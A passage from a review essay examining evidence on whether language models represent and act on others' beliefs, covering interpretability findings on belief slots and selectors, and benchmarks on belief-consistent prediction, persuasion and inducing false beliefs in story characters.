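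The process is close to a record of who did what. Much the same steps could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt links this record to belief with a rule that a character believes only what they did or could observe. It also includes an instruction to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief, so characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, and none has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, where characters do have false beliefs, and in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They chose models that did well on the task. Many others did badly, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, which got only 9% right when the story stated who could see whom.

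"Storing" a belief may also be a misleading description. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models read about someone putting objects into boxes, removing them or moving them. At the end of the text, probes in CodeLlama 13B identified the objects in the box named in the question with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the locations of all the objects were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. The model seems to gather the relevant information once the question appears, instead of updating a full record as it reads.

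Tang and colleagues found that when someone removes an object from a box, the models they studied mark the object as something not to name. This mark isn't limited to that box, and it causes errors. They didn't test beliefs, but the mark could be a particular problem in a moved-object story, where the chocolate is no longer in the basket but Sally still thinks it is.

### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

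Steele and his co-authors studied a conflict between belief and reality, which the stories about Bob and Carla don't include. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The model could attach a label to each colour, such as "blue, according to Anna", or it could store both colours in the same way and use the question to select one. Steele and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They call the part that stores a colour a value slot and the part that selects one a router.

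The researchers first compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. In an inferred case, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. For each kind of belief, the researchers kept the model fixed and searched for eight directions in its activations. They looked for directions where copying the activations' components along them from another story changed the model's answer to that story's colour. They then tested each set of directions on the other kind of belief.

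A transfer of 1 means that a subspace has the same effect on both kinds of belief. In the base models, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, compared with zero for random subspaces. So a part of the activations that controls what Anna is said to believe also largely controls what Carol must have inferred. But the two subspaces have only about three directions roughly in common. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the subspace for inferred beliefs still worked well on stated ones (0.89), but transfer in the other direction was only 0.47. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 did not show this difference.

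Stated and inferred beliefs reach the slot differently. When the researchers swapped which painter Carol had seen, the inferred belief changed in 99% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B, 98.5% for the 14B version and 99.5% for Mistral 7B. When they added a sentence about who saw what to a stated belief, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases for both Qwen models and 95% for Mistral. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model writes a stated colour into the slot directly and finds an inferred one through the kind of lookback that Prakash's group described. But changing the text shows only that the answer depends on what Carol saw, and they haven't located the lookback inside the network.

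They also tested how GPT-4o mini, whose activations aren't public, responds when a story states a character's belief about an object's colour and someone then repaints the object. If the character saw the repainting, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If she didn't, it gave the stated colour 84% of the time. When the story restated her belief after the repainting, the model always gave the stated colour. It therefore wasn't just repeating the last colour mentioned or always giving the colour the character had seen.

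### Choosing between belief and reality

A subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief affected those questions and questions about the real colour almost equally. This is evidence against the slot containing a label for belief, because if it did, the subspace should have had little effect on questions about the real colour. The result held at five depths in the 7B Qwen model, and when the stories were about materials instead of colours.

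Steele and colleagues tested whether a small part of the activations at the end of the question, a subspace, contains the colour or selects a point of view. They copied this subspace from a text about a different object and colour, such as one in which Ben believes a hat is green, into a question about the real colour of a red cup that Anna believes is blue. The answer would change from "red" to "green" if the subspace contained the colour, or to "blue" if it selected a point of view. The model gave the colour Anna believes every time. A similar subspace trained on reality switched answers about belief to the real colour, also every time.

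| Model | Slot: transfer between belief and reality | Selector: success on its own task | Selector: largest effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95% | 100% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87% | 100% | 1% |

The belief selector and the reality selector therefore can't replace each other. Before testing Mistral and OLMo 2, the researchers decided that an effect of 30% or more on the wrong task would count against separate selectors. The largest such effect they mention, across all the models, is 28%.

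Removing a selector had the opposite effect from copying it, moving the answers towards the other point of view. Without the belief selector, OLMo 2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, and without the reality selector, its accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same two accuracies fell from 60% to zero and from 77% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

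In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe on the activations at a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word described a belief or reality. This information is therefore present alongside the value, but the part that controls the answer doesn't depend on it, which a probe alone would not have shown.

The stories in this experiment contain only one believer, so the belief selector might pick out what Anna thinks, or just the colour in the clause about believing. It also worked with "reckons" or "is convinced" in place of "believes", so it doesn't depend on one particular verb. A better test would be a story in which Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is actually red. If the selector only chose belief over reality, the model would need something else to choose between Anna and Ben. The ordering IDs could do that. Steele and colleagues say that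 their selector may be close to the pointers in Prakash's account, but to find out, they would have to examine how the attention heads match tokens.

### The pull of reality and the size of the model

The models seem to default to reality. When the sentence was just "The cup is", they gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. In Qwen, the belief selector also had a small effect on reality questions, while the reality selector had almost no effect on belief questions. Mistral and OLMo 2 didn't show this asymmetry, so defaulting to reality doesn't seem to require it.

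Smaller models had trouble even with what Carol saw. Three models with about three billion parameters failed the painting task, while three with about seven billion solved it. Qwen 2.5 3B got 87% right, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came last. Steele and colleagues conclude that the ability appears between three and seven billion parameters. But Qwen was the only family they tested at both sizes, so for the other families we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of differences in training.

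Part of the change may also come from the prompt drawing out an ability the model already has. After four solved examples, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 87% regardless of sentence order. When belief and reality conflicted, examples raised the 7B base model to 95% but taught the 3B model a strategy that depended on sentence order. Steele and colleagues infer that the smaller model could already work out what someone saw but couldn't keep two conflicting values separate.

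### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues have only preliminary results for second-order beliefs. In their story, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B was right 9% of the time and usually gave the real colour instead, while the instruction-tuned version was right 94% of the time. When the prompt spelled out the steps (first what Ben believes, then how Anna sees it), the base model scored 99%, so it could combine the beliefs but didn't do so without that prompting.

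In the tuned model, a subspace trained on first-order beliefs transferred to second-order ones at 0.90, and transfer in the other direction was 1.00, so the model seems to reuse the same slot. In Qwen 2.5 14B, however, the second-order question had its own selector, which had no effect on first-order questions. Each finding comes from a single model. If both hold more widely, a model can use the same slot for different chains of beliefs but needs a way to select the right chain.

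### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

The slot may not be specific to belief. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), studies sentences in which something has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that these cases work the same way in language, with each opening a "mental space" in which the same thing can have different properties. Formal semanticists usually separate them because different inferences are valid in each.

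The companion paper covers Qwen 2.5, Pythia and Falcon 3, each with about three billion parameters. A selector trained on one kind of context, such as fiction, also worked on others, such as belief or time, with transfer of 0.71 to 0.89 across the models. Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts. Combining contexts, as in a painting of a photograph, produced a new selector but used the same slot.

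This suggests that at least part of what looks like theory of mind is a general ability to keep track of what holds in which context. This ability could still represent beliefs, just as a person might use the same memory for beliefs and for films. But it doesn't explain how a model works out what a particular person would believe. Neither paper includes a case like Pat's, where the text doesn't state the belief and the model has to infer "ball first" from what it has learned about novices.

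The paper on belief treats seven billion parameters as the smallest size at which researchers can study the mechanism, but the companion paper finds a selector in models less than half that size. These smaller models may have the selector but be unable to use it reliably when belief and reality conflict.

The companion paper gave a model a rule for sorting objects by colour and trained separate subspaces for the colour it reported and the conclusion it drew. Changing the conclusion subspace altered what the model inferred, separately from what it reported. A model might therefore state a value correctly but reason from a different one. However, the experiment used only one context and didn't involve a mistaken character.

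### Belief heads and sparse parameters

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), Yuheng Wu and colleagues identified very sparse patterns of parameters that, when disturbed, make models worse at theory of mind. Disturbing parameters can show that a task depends on them, but not what they represent.

*Mechanist* describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models with little human help. In one study, the system gave models prompts about a person with a false belief. For example, James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The system then asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. In Pythia 1B, it found one attention head that mattered most for answers about the person's belief and three that mattered most for answers about the facts.

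Switching off the "James" head reduced accuracy on his belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off the three "fact" heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% but raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. The system also found heads like these in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo.

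Pythia's developers released versions from throughout its training, so the system could also track when the heads formed. By about step 2,000 of 143,000, the model could report James's belief well. It learned to give the fact in spite of his belief later and more gradually. Each set of heads became more important as the ability it supported improved. The order is reversed in children, who tend to answer with the facts before they can answer with someone's false belief.

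However, the tasks differ because the text says what James thinks, so a model can answer by copying "Los Angeles". The early head may only copy from the text, while the later ones may recall facts and compete with it. This would also explain why the model got James's belief right every time once the "fact" heads were removed. The experiment could have separated copying from tracking beliefs by having James form his belief from what he saw, as Carol did, or by having two people disagree.

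The system also used a probe to detect which kind of question the model was answering and strengthened the matching heads. The net gain was smaller in larger models, at 15.3 percentage points for Pythia 410M, 8.8 for Pythia 1B and 3.5 for Pythia 2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt produced a gain of at most 3.1 points. Intervening on the heads can therefore correct answers as well as disrupt them.

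### Is a fitted subspace the model's own mechanism?

Steele's group found its subspaces by searching for directions that changed the answers as predicted. A flexible enough search might succeed even if the model normally works in another way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues generalize this objection. If researchers may translate between activations and a proposed algorithm in any way they like, they can match any network to any algorithm, so a match is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

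Steele and colleagues searched only linear subspaces, tested them on new combinations of names, objects and colours, and compared them with random subspaces. They also rely on two effects they did not train for. A subspace trained only on belief also changed answers about reality, and one trained only on stated beliefs also worked on inferred ones. A subspace that merely exploited a quirk of one question would be less likely to have such effects.

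Removing the selectors from an ordinary run destroyed the models' ability to answer. This answers the objection more directly than inserting something into the selectors, which could change the answers even if the models never normally used them. If the models didn't use the selectors, removing them should have had little effect. The researchers report this test for only two models, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right about beliefs only 60% of the time before the removal.

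One control failed in Qwen, where adding the belief selector to a question already about belief should have changed nothing but sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to copied activations that differ slightly from those the model normally produces. The 7B Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of stories, while the 14B model met them on all five.

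The stories are very simple, with short sentences, few names and a small set of colours. Tests with materials and different verbs help rule out some narrow explanations, but ordinary stories mix beliefs with hints, lies and events that matter later. The main experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the base models needed solved examples to answer reliably about both belief and reality. Today's strongest models may use the same mechanism, a more complicated version or something else.

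### Four standards for a belief

Even if the slot and selectors are real, they may not amount to a representation of a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote them for the model's own beliefs, so the standards need some changes before they apply to beliefs the model attributes to others.

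| Standard | The model's own belief about the cup | The belief it attributes to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually matches the facts | Matches what Anna believes, even if she is wrong |
| Coherence | Doesn't treat the cup as both blue and red | Contains contradictions only if Anna's beliefs do |
| Uniformity | Has the same form across subjects | Also has the same form across people and ways of forming a belief |
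| Use | Affects what the model says and does | Affects what it predicts about Anna, but not what it says is true |

Accuracy is easy to check when the story determines what Anna believes. It is harder to check for Pat, because researchers first have to find out what real novices expect.

The coherence requirement changes the most, because people sometimes contradict themselves and a model that always attributed consistent beliefs to them could be wrong. But the model should still draw simple inferences from the beliefs it attributes. If researchers change the slot so that Anna thinks the cup is red, the model should also answer that she doesn't think it is blue, and predict that a blue cup would surprise her. None of these studies reports such a test.

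The evidence is mixed on whether models represent all beliefs in the same way. They use the same slot for stated and inferred beliefs, and for beliefs about colours and materials. But a few random tokens made a character's belief harder to read in the Llama 2 models, and no one has shown that beliefs inferred from someone's expertise have the same form as those inferred from what the person saw.

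The removal experiments meet part of the standard of use, because the model can't output what Anna thinks without the selector. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether this amounts to a belief, and they didn't test the model on what Anna would do. Zhu and colleagues did test models on characters' actions. They steered Mistral along a direction they had found with belief questions, which raised its accuracy at predicting a mistaken character's actions from 30% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

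## Whether models act on the beliefs they attribute

Even after steering, Mistral was worse at predicting what mistaken characters would do than at answering questions about their beliefs. Larger models also show this gap, which children don't. GPT-5 shows it in stories that never mention what the character knows.

### Three questions about a can of Pringles

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "notice" and "believe", so the model has to work out for itself that Mary can't see into the can. Each story comes with three questions:

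- Awareness: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Action: will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. All three depend on the same fact about Mary, and guessing scores 50% on each. The table shows the percentage of right answers for seven of the 21 models:

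| Model | Awareness | Action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, almost always correctly answered that the character didn't know, but more than a third of the time it predicted that the character would act as if they did. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did best, but o1 did much worse than o1-preview, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably make its predictions match the beliefs it attributes.

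Judgement scores of 10% or 15% are too low to come from guessing, so these models consistently judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. The word "reasonable" may partly explain this, because someone could call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable and mean only that it turned out badly. But that ambiguity doesn't explain the errors about what Mary will do. Gu and colleagues also report that people answered the three types of question more consistently than the models did.

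The awareness scores may overstate how well models track what a character knows, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. A true-belief control, in which Mary opens the can and looks inside, would show how much of the 98.5% comes from tracking what she can see.

Adding the awareness question and the model's own reply to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. With the same addition, GPT-4o and Llama improved to over 80% on actions but stayed below 50% on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Asking the models to think step by step raised their judgement scores only to between 35% and 39%.

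In one scenario, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer said that a neighbour who knew or suspected that there was a snake inside would keep away and call animal control. The answer never addressed whether the neighbour could know about the snake, although GPT-4o could probably have answered that question correctly if asked. This fits the distinction that Wagner and colleagues draw between deciding that a situation calls for reasoning about beliefs and doing the reasoning.

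### Apples, oranges and film festivals

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a language model could predict actions well and still lack theory of mind, if it had no single account of how beliefs lead to actions. In their view, theory of mind is literally a theory, a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, which people use to predict and explain actions. Such a theory should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works the same way in different settings) and consistent (its predictions agree with its explanations). It doesn't have to be correct or human, since children and other primates may have different theories from adults.

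To test coherence, they described a room with a closed box next to a character called Jason and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about each container, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which one he would open. The researchers compared its answers with a rule that weighs what Jason expects to get against the effort of getting it:

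value of a container = worth of the best fruit he thinks is in it − cost of walking to it

Suppose fruit he likes is worth 10 to him, fruit he dislikes is worth 0, and the walk to the basket subtracts 3. If he likes only apples, and thinks the box contains oranges and the basket contains apples, the box is worth 0 and the basket 7, so he will walk to the basket. If he thinks both contain apples, the box is worth 10 and the basket 7, so he will choose the box. There are 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, and he should choose the basket in only four of them. The researchers also varied what the containers really hold, which should make no difference to his choice, and this made 243 versions.

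GPT-4o agreed with this rule more than with simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or costs. Muchovej and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o may be coherent. The test isn't very demanding, because always answering "box" is right 85% of the time. But GPT-4o agreed less with the "box" rule than with the full one, so it must have predicted some of the walks to the basket.

A second version of the problem, set at a foreign film festival, tests whether this ability transfers. The character has to choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Both last two hours, so the character can't see both. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking, so that every version of the first problem has a counterpart. GPT-4o's answers still matched the full rule best, but less closely than before, and a rule that ignored beliefs came second.

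They also ran the task in reverse, giving GPT-4o the action and asking what the character believed or wanted. If a single theory produced its answers, its probabilities in one setting should almost perfectly predict those in the other. The correlations were mostly much lower:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, given the desires | 0.78 |
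| The beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| The desires, given the beliefs | 0.18 |

However, the two settings are equivalent only if waiting 85 minutes longer for a film is like walking 50 steps for an apple. Someone with a good theory of mind might expect Jason to walk but not to wait. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rules rather than people answering the same questions, so we don't know how high the correlations would be for a person.

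The test of consistency doesn't have this problem, because it compares answers within one setting. Suppose Jason likes only apples and thinks there are apples in the basket, and GPT-4o gives a 0.9 probability that he will walk to the basket if he thinks the box contains oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it contains apples. If those two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Jason does walk to the basket, Bayes' rule gives:

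P(he thinks the box contains oranges | he walks) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

So when asked directly what Jason thinks is in the box, GPT-4o should give oranges a probability of about 0.9. Muchovej and colleagues added a more lenient test, which doesn't assume the model reasons in this Bayesian way. It requires only that when GPT-4o infers beliefs or desires from an action, it would predict the same action from those beliefs or desires. GPT-4o would fail if it explained Jason's walk by saying he thinks the box is full of apples, and then predicted that someone with this belief would open the box.

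GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both tests in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, which is a stronger claim, because two sets of answers can disagree often and still be related. The lenient test is the most convincing part of the study, since even a model with very odd assumptions about people should pass it.

The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, although they expect other models to have similar problems. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. A reasoning model could write out the costs and beliefs and apply the same procedure in both settings, so the results may not hold for today's models. The researchers plan to release their tests for use on other models.

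### Is a causal model necessary?

Muchovej and colleagues set their requirement because a model that understands why people act as they do can be expected to make reasonable predictions even in situations very unlike its training data. If a model has only learned which actions usually go with which descriptions, its success on familiar tests is much weaker evidence of how well it will predict in unfamiliar situations.

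In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) defend a weaker standard. They define theory of mind by the problem it solves, and argue that if a system predicts and responds to people correctly, it makes no practical difference whether it contains an explicit model of their minds. The system might rely on some other variable that is perfectly correlated with what people believe. They also point out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, methods with and without an internal model can produce the same behaviours. Requiring an internal model would therefore rule out systems that behave just as well without one. This is close to the dispute over whether a language model should match people's answers or the way they reach them.

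The weaker standard is reasonable if the model behaves correctly in every situation. But no one can test every situation, and a correlation that is perfect in one setting may fail in another. Tests of transfer and consistency can find such failures without examining the model's internals. If GPT-4o's answers contradict each other, some must be wrong, which counts against it even by Riemer's standard.

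In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen approached the question by asking what best predicts people's own inferences. Suppose Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" Listeners tend to assume that Paul believes Julian does. They are less likely to assume this if Paul says "think" instead of "know", or if they have heard that Julian is German rather than Cuban. People in an earlier experiment had rated how certain Paul was that Julian dances salsa, and Pan and Bergen asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to do the same.

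They compared the three with a Bayesian model that represents Paul's belief explicitly. It assumes that a speaker with belief b chooses an utterance u with probability

P(u | b) ∝ exp(α × [ln P(b | u) − cost(u)])

Here P(b | u) is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally would infer the speaker's belief, the cost term is larger for more complicated sentences, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best option. The model then estimates Paul's belief from what he said and how likely the claim was before he said it.

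The Bayesian model predicted people's ratings best. Its AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better, was 222, compared with 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Combining its predictions with any GPT model's gave a better fit than that GPT model alone, but not a better fit than the Bayesian model alone. Pan and Bergen conclude that predicting such inferences might require explicit belief representations, and that the partial representations Andreas describes are not enough.

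The comparison gives the Bayesian model an advantage, because three of its parameters were fitted to people's ratings in similar experiments, and nothing similar was done for the GPT models. The results also depend on the verb. For "know", GPT-4's ratings did not differ significantly from people's, while the Bayesian model's were somewhat too high. Pan and Bergen also assume that the GPT models have no explicit representation of beliefs, which they could not check. They show that a theory designed for this kind of inference predicts people's ratings better than three older general-purpose models do.

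### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues care most about whether a model adapts to the person or system it is dealing with. In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how well the model played by its regret:

regret per round = average of (best possible reward − reward received)

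Always playing paper against rock gives a regret of 0, and playing at random gives 1. They also had each model predict the partner's next move:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled (32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

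Llama 2 nearly always predicted its partner's next move correctly but still did almost as badly as random play. Including the partner's actual next move in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24, three times that of the counting program. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

But the models may have predicted the partner's moves without reasoning much about the partner. After a long series of "rock", a language model can predict another "rock" just by continuing the pattern. When the researchers posed the prediction task to Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, so part of the gap comes from a format that makes prediction especially easy.

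The distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, had the opposite problem. It played slightly better than the counting program, and far better than it would have by following its own predictions. But its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's. So predicting a partner's moves well doesn't guarantee playing well, or vice versa, and exploiting a very simple partner well doesn't guarantee success with one that responds.

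### Choosing what to reveal

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion game that, unlike rock-paper-scissors, requires a player to think about what the partner believes. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A from three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things the target may like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four and initially prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but will choose B if it learns all four.

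The persuader can't lie, so it has to reveal the right facts and withhold the others. In the "revealed" condition, it can see what the target knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask the target for this information. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing, and always chooses the best proposal given what it knows. Revealing facts at random succeeds at most about 7.5% of the time.

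The 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of revealed games but did not do significantly better than a 10% baseline in hidden ones. It tended to start by revealing facts and rarely asked about everything it needed to know. Its first message revealed about 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people.

Moore and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model lacks a causal understanding of other minds, but their own variations suggest that it could use what it learned about the target and mainly needed prompting to find it out. o1-preview won 80% of hidden games when each turn required an explicit choice between asking and revealing, and an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. Each variation had only 20 games, but the differences are large. A hint to consider asking questions wasn't enough.

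The same team then tested o3, a later reasoning model, and replaced the program with people. In Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, some human targets played a role with assigned preferences and others followed their own views. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded:

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
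| Program | people | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | people | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | people | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 asked 4.7 questions per hidden game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it also revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people, which could easily push the target towards B. With human targets who had assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still persuaded about half of them, though the program would have been persuaded in only 2% of those games.

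A model can persuade people without finding out what they think, so its success is poor evidence that it tracks their beliefs. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted to know, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good.

The numbers for human targets are rough. The researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their preferences, and the 94% comes from 18 games. o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in the hidden games. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3's failure against the program might reflect weak planning, limited memory or an unusually unhelpful partner.

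### Creating a belief by moving people and objects

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task by having the model give Sally the false belief. For example, the goal might be that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three goals, and some involve second-order beliefs.

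There were 600 tasks, 440 of which required at least one false belief. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each. The models also answered questions about matching stories in which the same beliefs had already come about, and had to get every question about a story right to pass. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, partly calculated from the published statistics:

| | True beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by answering questions |
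|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, did about as well as people when the goal was for everyone to hold a true belief, but it almost never succeeded when someone had to end up with a false one. A model can often produce true beliefs just by letting everyone watch, so the false-belief tasks are a better test of whether it acts on the beliefs it attributes.

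Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions about as well as GPT-5 or better, but were much worse at acting to bring the beliefs about. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, though it often succeeded on different tasks. Of the 102 false-belief tasks whose questions it failed, it completed 74 (73%) by acting. This was not far below its overall rate, so whether it answered a task's questions correctly did little to predict whether it could complete the task by acting.

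GPT-5 clearly beat the human participants, but their 54.8% is probably not the best people can do. The participants were online workers using an unfamiliar drag-and-drop program, although the researchers had first excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks. People's success also varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, so GPT-5 may have relied more on the wording. A rule such as "send the person away before moving the object" would also solve many of the simpler tasks.

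GPT-5's success here seems hard to reconcile with its 64.4% on the action questions in *SimpleToM*. One likely reason for the difference is that Slater's tasks specify which beliefs to produce, whereas the story about the Pringles doesn't mention what Mary believes. Slater's characters also go wherever the model sends them, and the model doesn't have to find out what they know. In this respect the tasks resemble Moore's revealed condition, in which o3 also beat people.

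### Does training on belief tasks carry over?

If models' main problem is applying what they can already infer, practice might help. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by reinforcement learning on questions from all seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for using the right format.

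Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%, and training on Hi-ToM raised its accuracy there from 44.4% to 82.9%. But on OpenToM, a set of stories not used in training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before training. Training also barely helped on FANToM questions that require a list of everyone who knew a fact, where the best trained version scored 45.9%, compared with 43% before training. Those questions depend on the same kind of knowledge as the yes-or-no ones, so the model seems to have learned the question format more than the skill.

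*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports more positive results. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM to 84.5%, above GPT-4o's 69%. The model was trained on beliefs up to third order but could also answer fourth-order questions, and it could handle longer and more detailed versions of the ExploreToM stories. Its performance on mathematics did not change.

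Sarangi and Salam found the same transfer to fourth-order questions, but their results give a reason to doubt that their model learned to work through nested beliefs. After training on Hi-ToM's first three orders, it got 94.2% of fourth-order questions right but only 73.3% of first-order ones. A model that worked through each belief should do no better on longer chains than on shorter ones. Hi-ToM has a shortcut that ignores most of the chain, and a model that had learned something like it could produce this pattern.

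Zhong and colleagues' training experiments also fit this explanation. The models are all small, and larger ones might learn something more general. The studies trained and tested models on questions about stories, so they don't show whether such training would help a model decide what to ask someone, or notice that Mary doesn't know about the mould before predicting what she will do.
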